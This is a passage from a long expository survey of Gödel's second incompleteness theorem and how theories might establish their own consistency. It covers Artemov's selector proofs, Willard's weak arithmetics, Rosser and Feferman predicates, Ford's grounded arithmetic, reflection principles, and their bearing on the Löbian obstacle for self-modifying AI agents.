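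No sequence of ordinary natural numbers can keep decreasing by 1 forever. But a proof is finite and can mention only finitely many of the κs. If it mentions ten, we can give them the values 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The method therefore doesn't create a contradiction. Weaver thinks any solution will probably need a non-standard device like this unless the problem itself changes.

### What the obstacle depends on

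The obstacle arises because the agent acts only on proof, keeps the same theory, and needs to be certain about everything its successors might do.

If the agent could act without a proof, Löb's theorem would not stop it from building a successor. Weaver's rule about assertibility already relaxes the requirement for a proof, and an agent could also believe in its own logic or rely on probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketch tiling results for some such agents. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one system that used probabilities to avoid the obstacle still had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

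A theory that changes over time is harder to use. Suppose A adopts reflection for T as a new axiom. It can now approve a successor that uses T. But if that successor will later adopt a new axiom in the same way, A's argument no longer covers it, because A's axiom states only that T is sound. Giving the successor a stronger theory from the start doesn't help either. A proof that the stronger theory is sound would also show that T is sound, since the stronger theory proves everything T proves.

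The demand for certainty about every action matters because A has to approve B before seeing any of B's proofs. If A stays in charge and checks each proof as it arrives, it never needs the general principle, but B can then act only as fast as A can check. Another possibility is to keep the learning part of the system fixed. In a comment on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, a reader suggests that this might be enough for a very powerful AI and might make it easier to show that the system has desirable properties.

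It may also be enough to prove something narrower about each change. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs should attach a proof to each modification, so that the whole system keeps certain properties. For example, a proof that a new gate controller never opens more than four gates at once need not show that everything the controller's theory proves is true.

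## The view that a theory can prove its own consistency if consistency is stated case by case

Gödel's second theorem concerns one sentence, Con(PA). In *The Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2019) argued that this sentence is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent, and that PA can prove the weaker claim. He gave a mathematical proof that no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1, and showed that the proof needs only PA's axioms. Logicians debated the preprint on a mailing list that spring, and a journal published a shorter version in 2025. The main dispute is over what the proof establishes.

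### Non-standard numbers

PA's axioms hold for the natural numbers, but they also hold in structures with extra objects. We can get such a structure by adding a new symbol c to PA, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof in this enlarged theory can use only finitely many of the new axioms, and a large enough natural number would satisfy those. So no proof leads to a contradiction, and by Gödel's completeness theorem some structure satisfies all the axioms. In that structure, c is larger than every natural number. Logicians call such objects non-standard numbers.

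They behave much like ordinary numbers. Since PA's axioms hold for c, it has a successor and a predecessor, and it is either even or odd. It is not its own successor, unlike ∞ in the simplest non-standard model of Q, because PA proves that no number is. No formula of PA holds for exactly the ordinary numbers. Such a formula would hold for 0, and for n + 1 whenever it held for n, so by induction it would hold for everything in the structure, including c.

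If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), so there is a structure in which PA's axioms hold and Con(PA) is false. Some object in that structure satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". This object is not an ordinary number, since PA proves of each ordinary number that it codes no such proof. Artemov calls the object Gödel's "monster". It doesn't decode into a finite list of formulas, so nobody could write down the "proof" it codes.

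Consistency concerns only finite derivations. But the "for every x" in Con(PA) covers all the objects in a structure, so Con(PA) excludes monsters as well. Artemov therefore represents consistency by an infinite series of sentences, which he calls the consistency scheme:

- 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1.
- 1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1.
- 2 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and so on.

PA already proves each of these sentences, so adding them all as axioms gives no new theorems, whereas adding Con(PA) does. Artemov calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to conclude that PA cannot prove its own consistency because it cannot prove Con(PA). Con(PA) is stronger than the case-by-case statement, which may still be provable.

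Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, also argues that PA can confirm that the scheme expresses consistency. Informally, this is trivial, because every sentence in the series is true exactly when no derivation ends in 0 = 1. To carry out the argument in PA, he writes "every sentence in the series is true" as a single sentence of arithmetic, which is possible because the sentences in the series are so simple. PA then proves that this single sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), so the scheme is weaker than Con(PA) only as long as it remains a series of separate sentences.

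### Proving a whole series

A finite proof cannot list infinitely many cases, but it can give a method that handles each one. Complete induction is an example. It lets us assume, when proving φ for a number, that φ holds for all smaller numbers. There is one such principle for each formula φ, and the textbook method proves each one in PA by applying ordinary induction to the formula "φ holds for every number below x".

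Artemov turns this practice into a definition. A selector proof of a series F(0), F(1), F(2), … in PA has two parts. The selector is a program s that takes a number n and outputs a PA proof of F(n). The verifier is an ordinary PA proof of one sentence:

for every x, s(x) codes a proof of F(x)

Artemov requires the selector to be a program whose loops all have limits fixed in advance, so it always halts. Both parts are finite, and a computer can check them.

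Selector proofs lie between two more familiar kinds of provability. The table compares all three for the case where F(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

| What PA would have to prove | Can PA do it? |
|---|---|
| F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, each by its own proof | yes |
| for every x, s(x) codes a proof of F(x) | yes, by Artemov's proof |
| for every x, F(x) | no, by Gödel's theorem |

Artemov thinks that separate proofs of all the cases are not enough, because PA might be unable to show that they all exist. For example, no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1, because PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers. PA can confirm this for each derivation by calculation, but it cannot carry out the argument from the truth of its axioms, because it cannot define truth.

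Selector proofs give PA no new theorems. If PA proves the verifier's sentence, then for any particular number, such as 7, it proves that s(7) codes a proof of F(7). PA also proves "if s(7) codes a proof of F(7), then F(7)", because it can prove this limited form of its own soundness for any particular proof and sentence. PA therefore already proves F(7).

Artemov traces the idea to Hilbert, whose method for proving consistency was to convert any given derivation into a special form. The method also required a proof that the conversion always succeeds and that no derivation in the special form ends in a contradiction. Artemov does not claim that Hilbert explicitly defined consistency as a series.

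One simple selector proof concerns PA^ω, the theory formed by starting with PA, adding its consistency sentence, then adding the consistency sentence of the result, and so on through every finite stage. Given a derivation in PA^ω, one can find a stage that includes every axiom the derivation uses. The consistency sentence for that stage is itself an axiom of PA^ω, so PA^ω can prove that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. In 2021 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked Artemov what is wrong with this argument, given that PA^ω cannot prove Con(PA^ω). Artemov answered that nothing is wrong. The argument proves the series, using different axioms for different derivations, but does not prove the single sentence Con(PA^ω).

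### A truth definition for each derivation

PA has no consistency sentences among its axioms, so its selector needs another method. The natural argument is that PA cannot prove 0 = 1 because its axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false. PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, but not for all sentences at once. The level depends on how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate.

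If a sentence has no unbounded quantifiers, we can calculate whether it is true. The sentence "there is an x such that φ(x)", where φ can be calculated, is true if the calculation succeeds for some number. For "there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y)" to be true, there must be one x for which the calculation succeeds with every y. The definition of truth therefore needs as many alternations of quantifiers as the sentences it covers. This gives a series of formulas True₁, True₂, True₃ and so on, called partial truth definitions, one for each level of alternation, but no single formula covers all levels. For each sentence P within level n, PA proves that P is equivalent to Trueₙ(⌜P⌝).

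Given a derivation D in PA, Artemov's selector builds a PA proof that D does not end in 0 = 1:

1. Read through D and find a level n high enough for every formula in it.
2. Write down the truth definition Trueₙ.
3. Prove that each axiom in D is true by this definition. PA can do so because it proves the axiom, and also proves that the axiom is equivalent to the statement that it is true.
4. Prove that the rules of inference lead from true formulas to true formulas. Working through D line by line, conclude that every formula in it is true.
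5. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true by this definition.
6. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

If D is the one-line proof of 0 = 0, the truth definition only has to compare the two sides of an equation. If D uses induction for a formula with many alternating quantifiers, the truth definition has to be much more complicated. The six steps are mechanical in either case, so a program can carry them out, and PA can prove that the program always outputs a valid proof.

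### What Gödel's theorem still rules out

The main ingredients of this proof are old. In 1952 the logician Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments, the theories with only finitely many of PA's axioms. His proof also uses partial truth definitions.

By Mostowski's theorem, PA proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments separately, and larger fragments require induction for more complicated formulas. PA cannot prove the single sentence "every finite fragment of PA is consistent", because that sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). The two are equivalent because every derivation in PA uses finitely many axioms and so belongs to some finite fragment.

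Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, uses this feature to say exactly which proofs Gödel's theorem forbids. A selector proof is compact if PA can prove that all the selector's outputs are proofs in one finite fragment of PA. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, showed that F(0), F(1), F(2), … has a compact selector proof exactly when PA proves "for every x, F(x)":

- Suppose the selector's outputs are all proofs in one finite fragment. PA can prove reflection for that fragment, so it can conclude that F(x) holds for every x.
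- Suppose PA proves "for every x, F(x)". The proof uses only finitely many axioms, and these are enough to prove each case.

Gödel's theorem therefore rules out every compact proof of PA's consistency. Artemov's proof is non-compact, because longer and more complicated derivations can require more of PA's induction axioms. In *Two Models of Consistency* (2026), he proposes that Gödel's theorem shows only that no finite fragment of PA can prove PA consistent.

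Other mathematical statements, such as Goodstein's theorem, behave the same way. The theorem is that certain sequences of numbers always end at zero, though they may grow enormously at first. The usual proof needs Gentzen's induction up to the ordinal ε₀. But for any particular starting number, induction up to some smaller ordinal is enough, and PA can justify that. So PA proves each case, though it cannot prove the general theorem, and Gadsby notes that PA has a selector proof of the series. Anyone who concludes from a selector proof that PA proves its own consistency should, by the same standard, conclude that PA proves Goodstein's theorem. But logicians usually cite the theorem as a natural truth about numbers that PA cannot prove.

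### The debate of 2019

*Forward* (Chow, 2019), a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, pointed out that Gödel's theorem is strictly about the string of symbols Con(PA). To conclude that no elementary proof of PA's consistency exists, we must also assume that any such proof could be turned into a proof of Con(PA) within PA. Artemov has to reject this assumption. Chow found that position tenable but not new. He thought it had never become popular because people hesitate to accept a pattern with infinitely many instances as an elementary proof, even if each instance is one.

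Chow also objected that if proving each case were enough, any proof of Goldbach's conjecture, however advanced its methods, would make the conjecture provable by elementary means, because a calculation can confirm each case. Artemov replied that his argument for PA used a specific elementary construction and did not apply to every true series. His later definition makes this explicit by requiring a verifier.

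Heck (2019) agreed in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that the verifier makes a difference. For example, mathematicians have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, so PA can confirm each case. But this gives us no reason to believe PA can prove that it can confirm every case.

The appeal to non-standard numbers met more resistance. Artemov had compared a non-standard "proof" of 0 = 1 to the complex number i, which satisfies x² + 1 = 0 but does not refute the claim that no real number does. In his view, such a "proof" is just as irrelevant to PA's consistency. Chow replied with the statement that no three integers have cubes that sum to 42, which was an open problem at the time. If it were true but unprovable in PA, some structure would contain non-standard integers whose cubes sum to 42. By Artemov's reasoning, the usual formula for the statement would then be too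 strong. The same would apply to any arithmetical statement of this form, and Chow was not prepared to be that sceptical.

Artemov partly accepts this consequence in his journal paper. A PA proof of "for every x, F(x)" establishes every case, so mathematicians can still use such formulas to show that something is provable. But in his view, the lack of such a proof never shows that PA cannot establish the series.

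Heck asked what it could mean to understand Con(PA) except in its standard interpretation, in which the variables range over ordinary numbers. Under that interpretation, Con(PA) is true exactly when no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1. Artemov agrees, but argues that what PA can prove depends on every structure in which its axioms hold. His verifier also begins with "for every x", so it covers non-standard numbers. He thinks this is not a problem, because the selector still outputs an ordinary proof for each ordinary number.

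### A selector that would work even if PA were inconsistent

Heck had a more serious objection. The verifier for the consistency scheme implies that, for every x, PA proves "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Heck showed that IΣ₁, a fragment of PA, can prove the corresponding statement about any theory that includes Q, even PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. As with Weaver's machine, the statement holds whether or not the theory is consistent, because a consistent theory can confirm each case by calculation and an inconsistent theory proves everything.

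Artemov answered that he had considered this statement in his preprint and rejected it as a way of expressing consistency. Heck replied that Artemov's own proof, when formalised, is simply a proof of that statement.

In his journal paper, Artemov describes a trivial selector based on the same two cases. It checks whether x codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. If not, it outputs the calculation that shows this. If so, it extends the coded proof into a proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1, since anything follows from 0 = 1. PA can prove that the output is always a valid proof, so this selector meets the formal definition.

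Artemov agrees that the trivial selector does not prove consistency. In the bad case it would produce what he calls a "fake proof". He therefore requires a meaningful mathematical argument that a given derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. The argument must also be formalisable in PA, which confirms that it uses no assumptions beyond PA's axioms. His argument from partial truth definitions meets the first requirement, but the trivial selector doesn't. He adds that defenders of the standard view rely on a similar judgement when they prefer Con(PA) to a sentence built from Rosser's predicate.

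This is a fair reply, but it means that the evidence for consistency comes from the informal argument and not from the formal proof. A criterion that Gadsby credits to the logician Aleksandar Ignjatović makes this clear. PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves

Con(PA) → Con(W)

If W is PA, this is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which is true by logic alone. The existence of a selector proof therefore gives no reason to believe that PA is consistent. The argument from partial truth definitions does give a reason, but only to someone who already accepts PA's axioms. Artemov notes that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust the theory.

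The verifier also falls short of Con(PA), because going from "every case is provable" to "every case is true" requires reflection. Artemov replies that PA can take this step for each particular number by checking that particular proof. This is enough if consistency is a series of statements, but not if it is one general statement.

Heck suggested that someone who accepts such schematic proofs is using a system stronger than PA, and that Hilbert would then need to prove the stronger system consistent. Artemov answers that selector proofs add no individual theorems to PA. They do add a new sense in which PA can prove something general.

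### How far the method reaches

In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) extended the method to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard set theory. The selector lists the axioms a derivation uses, constructs a proof in ZF that these finitely many axioms are consistent, and extends that proof to show that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. The method works for any theory T with a program that turns each finite list of T's axioms into a proof in T that they are consistent.

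Grobner distinguishes three grades of uniformity:

| Grade | What the theory T has |
|---|---|
| Scheme-level | One program that outputs a T proof of each sentence in the consistency scheme. The trivial selector is enough. |
| Finite-fragment | A program that finds the axioms each derivation uses and relies on a T proof that those axioms are consistent. |
| Full | A T proof of the single sentence Con(T). |

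Gödel's theorem excludes only full uniformity. The finite-fragment grade requires a particular construction, which replaces part of Artemov's informal demand for a meaningful proof with something we can check. But meeting this grade doesn't guarantee that a theory is sound. Both Grobner's and Artemov's constructions apply to every theory in the language of arithmetic that has a computable list of axioms and includes PA. One of these is Solovay's theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, so this theory has a selector proof of its own consistency. On Artemov's view, this does not conflict with the added axiom, because any number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 must be non-standard.

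PA cannot give a selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed this out to Artemov in 2019. By the criterion above, such a proof would require PA to prove that if PA is consistent, then so is PA + Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency sentence, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The same argument applies to every theory that includes PA + Con(PA).

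Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov found that PA does have selector proofs of the consistency of some stronger theories, including PA plus "slow consistency", a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still cannot prove. Gadsby showed that using a selector to prove that a second selector works proves nothing that a single selector cannot.

Gadsby also used ordinals to compare selector proofs with ordinary ones. Suppose we allow an infinite rule that derives "for every x, F(x)" from all the premises F(0), F(1), F(2), …. A proof with this rule is an infinitely branching tree whose height is an ordinal. PA proves a sentence exactly when it can verify such a tree for that sentence with a height below ε₀. It has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2), … exactly when it can verify a tree for "for every x, F(x)" with a height of at most ε₀.

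### Which disagreements are about words

Everyone can accept that PA proves the verifier's sentence and, if consistent, does not prove Con(PA). Whether PA thereby "proves its own consistency" depends largely on what that phrase means. Artemov recommends using the scheme to study Hilbert's program and Con(PA) to compare the strength of theories. Cheng (2020), in *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, judges that Artemov's work vindicates Hilbert's program to some extent, but notes that Con(T) remains the standard consistency statement.

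Hilbert hoped that arithmetic could justify set theory, but stating consistency as a series doesn't make this possible. If PA had a selector proof of ZF's consistency, PA would prove that ZF is consistent if PA is. Since ZF proves Con(PA), ZF would then prove its own consistency sentence, which is impossible if ZF is consistent.

Artemov also thinks his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, but it doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. An agent's theory can show that, for every proof t and sentence P, it proves "if t codes a proof of P, then P". This selector proof guarantees that the agent could confirm each of its successor's conclusions once it had the successor's proof. But to approve the successor in advance, the agent needs one general statement that all those conclusions will be true, which a selector proof doesn't supply.

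## The view that a different theory or a different notion of proof escapes the limit

Some consistent theories prove, in a single general sentence, that they are consistent. Gödel's second theorem doesn't apply to them because they lack something that its proof requires. From 1993 on, the computer scientist Dan Willard built such theories by weakening arithmetic. J. Barkley Rosser's and Solomon Feferman's definitions leave PA at full strength but change what counts as provable. More recently, the computer scientist Bryan Ford has changed the logic.

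### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Willard adds consistency as an axiom. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms together with this sentence", which Willard calls an "I am consistent" axiom. By Gödel's theorem, adding it to PA makes the theory inconsistent. According to Willard's *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020), Kleene was the first to notice how to write such sentences and warned that they can make a theory inconsistent. Willard looked for theories weak enough to remain consistent with such an axiom added.

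Willard's theories replace multiplication with operations that never give a result larger than their inputs, such as subtraction (where 3 − 5 counts as 0) and division rounded down. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard, 2018) shows how to define addition and multiplication from these two. The statement x + y = z means that z − x = y and z is at least x. If x and y are not zero, x × y = z means that z ÷ x is y but (z − 1) ÷ x is less than y. For example, 3 × 4 = 12 because 12 ÷ 3 is 4, while 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3.

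A theory with these definitions can check any multiplication and check whether a number codes a proof, but it cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Willard's main system keeps addition as a basic operation, so it does prove that every pair of numbers has a sum.

Willard's main system loses less mathematics than one might expect. For any fixed k, it proves that every two numbers below 2ᵏ have a product. It also proves, in its own notation, every theorem of PA of the form "all numbers have property F", where a calculation can check F for each number. For example, if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, so does this system. Starting from PA plus Con(PA) instead gives a system that proves both PA's consistency and its own.

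The system lacks short proofs that very large numbers exist. Squaring 2 a hundred times gives 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, so PA can quickly prove that this number exists. Reaching it by doubling takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than anyone could write down.

### Where the diagonal argument stops

The proof of Löb's theorem repeatedly builds longer proofs from shorter ones. To formalize this argument, a theory has to prove that the code of the longer proof exists whenever the codes of the shorter ones do. Joining two texts of n binary digits gives a text of 2n digits, which is about as long as the product of the two codes, while their sum has at most n + 1 digits. A theory that cannot prove that products exist may therefore be unable to prove that the joined text exists. Some structure that satisfies its axioms can contain the code of a proof but not the code of the longer proof built from it.

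Such a theory can assert that 0 = 1 has no proof but cannot infer that its Gödel sentence has no proof. That inference is what turns a proof of Con(T) into a contradiction.

Willard's main system also needs a restriction on proofs. Ordinary proofs use modus ponens, the rule that allows Q to be inferred from P and "if P, then Q". Willard's system instead uses semantic tableaux, which lack this rule. A tableau proof of Q starts from "not Q" and breaks it and the axioms into simpler parts, branching wherever there is an "or", until every branch contains some sentence and its negation. Tableaux can prove everything ordinary proofs can. But simply joining a tableau proof of P to one of "if P, then Q" does not give a proof of Q, and the shortest proof of Q may be far longer than both.

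In 2020 Willard showed that a small change to the tableau method makes Gödel's theorem apply again. The change is to allow "P or not P" as an axiom for any P. This adds no new theorems, since tableaux can already prove every such sentence. But if we have proofs of P and of "if P, then Q", we can now prove Q by splitting the tableau into a branch with P and a branch with "not P". We attach the proof of "if P, then Q" to the first branch and the proof of P to the second. This again lets us combine proofs with little added length, and the theory with its "I am consistent" axiom becomes inconsistent. The axiom is about the method of proof, so changing the method also changes what the axiom claims.

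Willard sums up the known boundary by asking which operations a theory can prove always have a result:

| Operations | Kind of proof | Can the theory affirm its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| None, not even adding 1 | ordinary | some theories can |
| Adding 1 | ordinary | no natural theory can |
| Adding 1 and addition | tableau | some theories can |
| Adding 1, addition and multiplication | tableau | natural theories cannot |

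These theories "prove" their consistency only because an axiom asserts it. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), Willard compares the axiom to an instinctive faith and calls it "less than a full-scale proof". The evidence that the axiom does not introduce a contradiction is a proof from outside the system, in which Willard shows that the system is consistent if the ordinary arithmetical axioms he started from are true. Still, unlike PA, Willard's systems can contain an axiom asserting their own consistency without becoming inconsistent.

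### How far down Gödel's theorem reaches

Even Q, which cannot prove that x + y = y + x, is not weak enough to escape the limit and prove its own consistency. Visser (2026) compares two very different proofs of this in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*.

Pavel Pudlák's 1985 proof uses a cut, which is a range of numbers that contains 0, the successor of each of its members, and every number smaller than any of its members. PA proves by induction that a cut contains every number. Q cannot prove this, so it is consistent with Q that a cut leaves some numbers out. Pudlák found a cut within which Q can prove enough arithmetic to carry out Gödel's argument. If Q proved that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, it would also prove this for the numbers in the cut, and by Gödel's argument Q would be inconsistent.

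The older proof, which Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson published in 1976, concerns a theory so small that its consistency is obvious. In one version, its language has only two sentences, "0 = 1" and "if 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The conditional is its only axiom and modus ponens its only rule. Deriving 0 = 1 would require 0 = 1 on an earlier line, so the theory cannot prove it.

Bezboruah and Shepherdson showed that PA⁻ cannot prove even this. PA⁻ consists of the usual algebraic laws for addition, multiplication and order, without induction, and it is stronger than Q. They built a structure that satisfies PA⁻ and contains a code for a strange "proof". Write A for the axiom and F for 0 = 1. The lines of the proof run

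A, A, A, …  …, F, F, F

with infinitely many of each. Every F has an A and another F somewhere before it, so every F follows by modus ponens. There is no first F, and hence no line at which the error occurs. In PA, induction rules this out, because any proof that contained F would have to contain a first F. PA⁻ has no such principle, so it cannot prove the tiny theory consistent. Neither PA⁻ nor Q can then prove its own consistency.

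The logician Georg Kreisel thought results like this had no philosophical interest. Q cannot prove simple facts about how proofs combine, so in his view the sentence Con(Q) does not express consistency within Q. Bezboruah and Shepherdson accepted the objection and published their theorem as a technical exercise. Visser rejects it. He argues that if Con(Q) expresses consistency when we read it as a statement about the natural numbers, it still does so when we ask whether Q proves it. Mathematicians often ask whether a theorem can be proved without the axiom of choice, and they don't think the theorem's meaning changes when the axiom is dropped.

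Kreisel's objection would apply equally to Willard's theories, which also have trouble combining proofs. If Visser is right, Willard's axiom does state consistency for the kind of proof it mentions, and the theory's weakness affects only what else it can derive.

### Changing what counts as provable

Because Rosser's predicate counts a proof of P only if no smaller number codes a proof of "not P", PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense:

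1. PA proves that 0 is not 1. Let k be the code of one such proof.
2. A number larger than k cannot code a proof of 0 = 1 that counts, because k is smaller and codes a proof of the negation.
3. PA checks the numbers up to k one by one. If PA is consistent, none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1.

The same argument works for every sentence that PA refutes. Saitou and Noguchi list this property as a separate condition on provability predicates. By Löb's theorem, the ordinary predicate lacks it if PA is consistent.

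Rosser's predicate satisfies D1, the condition that if PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that the predicate holds of that sentence. *Visibility Theory* (2026) points out that D2 or D3 must then fail, since otherwise Löb's theorem would apply. The usual argument for D2 fails because a number smaller than the code of the proof of Q, formed by joining proofs of P and "if P then Q", might code a proof of "not Q". This never happens if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that.

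In 1960, Feferman gave a new description of PA's axioms while keeping the usual notion of proof. On his description, a sentence is an axiom if it is one of PA's usual axioms and the set of usual axioms with codes up to its own is consistent. If PA is consistent, this picks out exactly the usual axioms. PA can also prove that each particular axiom fits the description, because, as Mostowski showed, PA proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments.

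PA can now easily prove that no contradiction follows from the axioms described this way. A derivation of 0 = 1 would use finitely many axioms, one of which would have the largest code. By the description, all the axioms up to and including that one are consistent together, so they cannot yield 0 = 1.

Feferman's description of the axioms is unusual because whether a sentence is an axiom depends on a claim about all possible proofs, which no finite calculation can confirm. D1 and D2 still hold, but D3 fails because PA, given only that some proof exists, cannot prove that it could verify the axioms in that proof. Saitou and Noguchi's version of Gödel's theorem excludes this description by requiring a simpler formula for the axioms.

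### Do these sentences still express consistency?

Both sentences could be true even if PA were inconsistent. If the shortest proof of 0 = 1 in PA ran to a million pages, it would not satisfy Rosser's predicate, because PA has a much shorter proof that 0 is not 1. Feferman's description would leave out every axiom from the point where the list became inconsistent. A proof of either sentence therefore gives no assurance about ordinary derivations in PA.

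The philosopher Michael Detlefsen questioned whether this settles the matter. In his 1986 book *Hilbert's Program*, he argued that Gödel's theorem covers only predicates that satisfy the derivability conditions. To conclude that a theory cannot establish its own consistency, one must also show that every acceptable notion of provability satisfies those conditions, and Detlefsen found the usual arguments for this inadequate. Hilbert valued strong theories as instruments for reaching simple, checkable results. Someone with this aim could follow Rosser's standard and accept a derivation only if no earlier one contradicts it, and Rosser's sentence would then describe the theory actually in use.

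A drawback of this defence is that a mathematician who had proved P and "if P, then Q" would have to search all the smaller numbers for a proof of "not Q" before accepting Q. If PA is consistent, no search will find such a proof. But anyone who knew this in advance would already know that PA is consistent in the ordinary sense.

The logician Robert Jeroslow showed in the 1970s that giving up D2 is not enough to escape the theorem. His argument applies to a stronger consistency statement, that no sentence and its negation are both provable. It also needs a slightly stronger form of D3, one that holds for every name PA has for a sentence's code. Let J be the statement that J's negation is provable.

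1. Suppose J is true. Then "not J" is provable.
2. By D3, it is provable that "not J" is provable. That is, J is provable.
3. So if J is true, both J and "not J" are provable. The theory can prove this conditional.
4. If the theory also proves that this never happens to any sentence, it proves "not J".
5. By D1, it then proves that "not J" is provable, which is J. The theory is inconsistent.

No step of the argument uses D2 to combine two proofs. If we treat "not not P" as P, PA can prove that Rosser's predicate never holds of both a sentence and its negation, since whichever proof comes first disqualifies the other. The argument then implies that the predicate violates this form of D3, whether or not it satisfies D2.

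Grobner describes a version of Jeroslow's result that drops D3 instead and modifies the consistency statement. The modification is needed because Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2, yet PA proves the ordinary consistency sentence built from it.

### Ford's grounded arithmetic

The usual proof of Gödel's theorem also assumes classical logic, in which "P or not P" holds for every sentence. In grounded arithmetic, one may assert a statement only if a computation that halts supports it. *Have a thing?* (Bobrow, Ford and Milenković, 2025) presents a basic version in which a term whose computation runs forever has no value. One may even define a sentence as its own negation. Evaluating it never ends, so the system proves neither the sentence nor its negation, and no contradiction follows.

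*Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) added statements about all numbers. Such a statement is true if the system's own proof search finds an argument that works for an arbitrary number, and false if the system refutes it for a particular number. Unlike Willard's theories, the resulting system, RGA, proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product.

In Curry's paradox, one assumes that C is true, derives 0 = 1, and concludes that if C is true, then 0 = 1. RGA's logic blocks the last step because it allows that conclusion only if the assumption has a truth value, and evaluating C never gives one.

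Ford used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove that RGA is sound and consistent. A system can therefore prove that multiplication always has a result, define functions by unrestricted recursion and still avoid contradiction, provided its logic is not classical. But Isabelle/HOL is a separate, classical system, so this proof, like Gentzen's for PA, comes from outside the system and doesn't show that RGA can prove its own consistency.

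Ford also found that, for some general statements, RGA proves every numerical case but the statement itself has no truth value. Checking separately that each number fails to code a proof of 0 = 1 would therefore not establish in RGA that no number codes one.

RGA can, however, express more about itself than PA can. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines truth for RGA's entire language within RGA, which Tarski's theorem forbids for consistent classical theories with arithmetic. But defining truth is a form of self-description and does not amount to proving that every theorem is true.

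RGA cannot prove that its own unbounded searches have yes-or-no answers. *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) studies an extension that supplies those answers. The extended system neither proves nor refutes its Gödel sentence, and it remains consistent when one adds what Ford calls "true fictions" as axioms. The system gains these statements by adopting them, as Willard's does with "I am consistent", and a proof about the system shows that they cause no contradiction.

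## The view that trust in one's own reasoning is adopted and not proved

Mathematicians who use PA rely on its theorems without demanding a proof that PA is sound. Feferman thought that this reliance commits them to more than PA can prove. He argued that anyone who fully accepts PA's axioms and rules ought also to accept that PA is consistent and that its theorems are true, and can add these statements as new axioms. *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2018) quotes his remark that Gödel's theorems point to larger and larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". On this view, people adopt trust in a theory by using it, and the new axioms only make that trust explicit.

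### What each new axiom adds

Suppose we start with PA, add Con(PA), then add the consistency sentence of the enlarged theory, and so on. In the table, □ always means provability in PA.

| Theory | Its new axiom is equivalent to | In words |
|---|---|---|
| PA₁ = PA + Con(PA) | ¬□(0 = 1) | PA does not prove 0 = 1 |
| PA₂ = PA₁ + Con(PA₁) | ¬□□(0 = 1) | PA does not prove that PA proves 0 = 1 |
| PA₃ = PA₂ + Con(PA₂) | ¬□□□(0 = 1) | PA does not prove that PA proves that PA proves 0 = 1 |

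The second row holds because PA₁ is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes Con(PA), which means that PA proves "0 = 1 is provable".

PA₁ proves that PA has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5, which PA itself cannot prove. It also proves that PA cannot prove Con(PA), and therefore that Solovay's theory (PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent) is consistent. But PA₂ can prove that PA never proves its own inconsistency, while PA₁ cannot.

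The reflection principle for PA yields all of these axioms at once. If □□□(0 = 1) held, one instance of reflection would give □□(0 = 1), a second would give □(0 = 1), and a third would give 0 = 1.

A stronger form, uniform reflection, adds an axiom for each formula φ(x) stating that, for every number n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. This allows the step from "every case is provable" to "every case is true", which Artemov's selector proofs lack. PA can prove that it proves Goodstein's theorem for each starting number, so PA plus uniform reflection proves the theorem itself.

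Adding such axioms is safe only if the original theory is sound. Solovay's theory, for example, proves its own inconsistency, so adding a sentence asserting its consistency produces a contradiction.

### Turing's and Feferman's sequences

In 1939 Alan Turing continued the process past the finite stages. Stage ω combines the axioms of every finite stage, stage ω + 1 adds reflection for stage ω, and so on through larger ordinals. A computer must be able to list the axioms at each stage, so we need a program that describes the ordinal. Many programs can describe the same ordinal, and the choice of program affects what the resulting theory proves.

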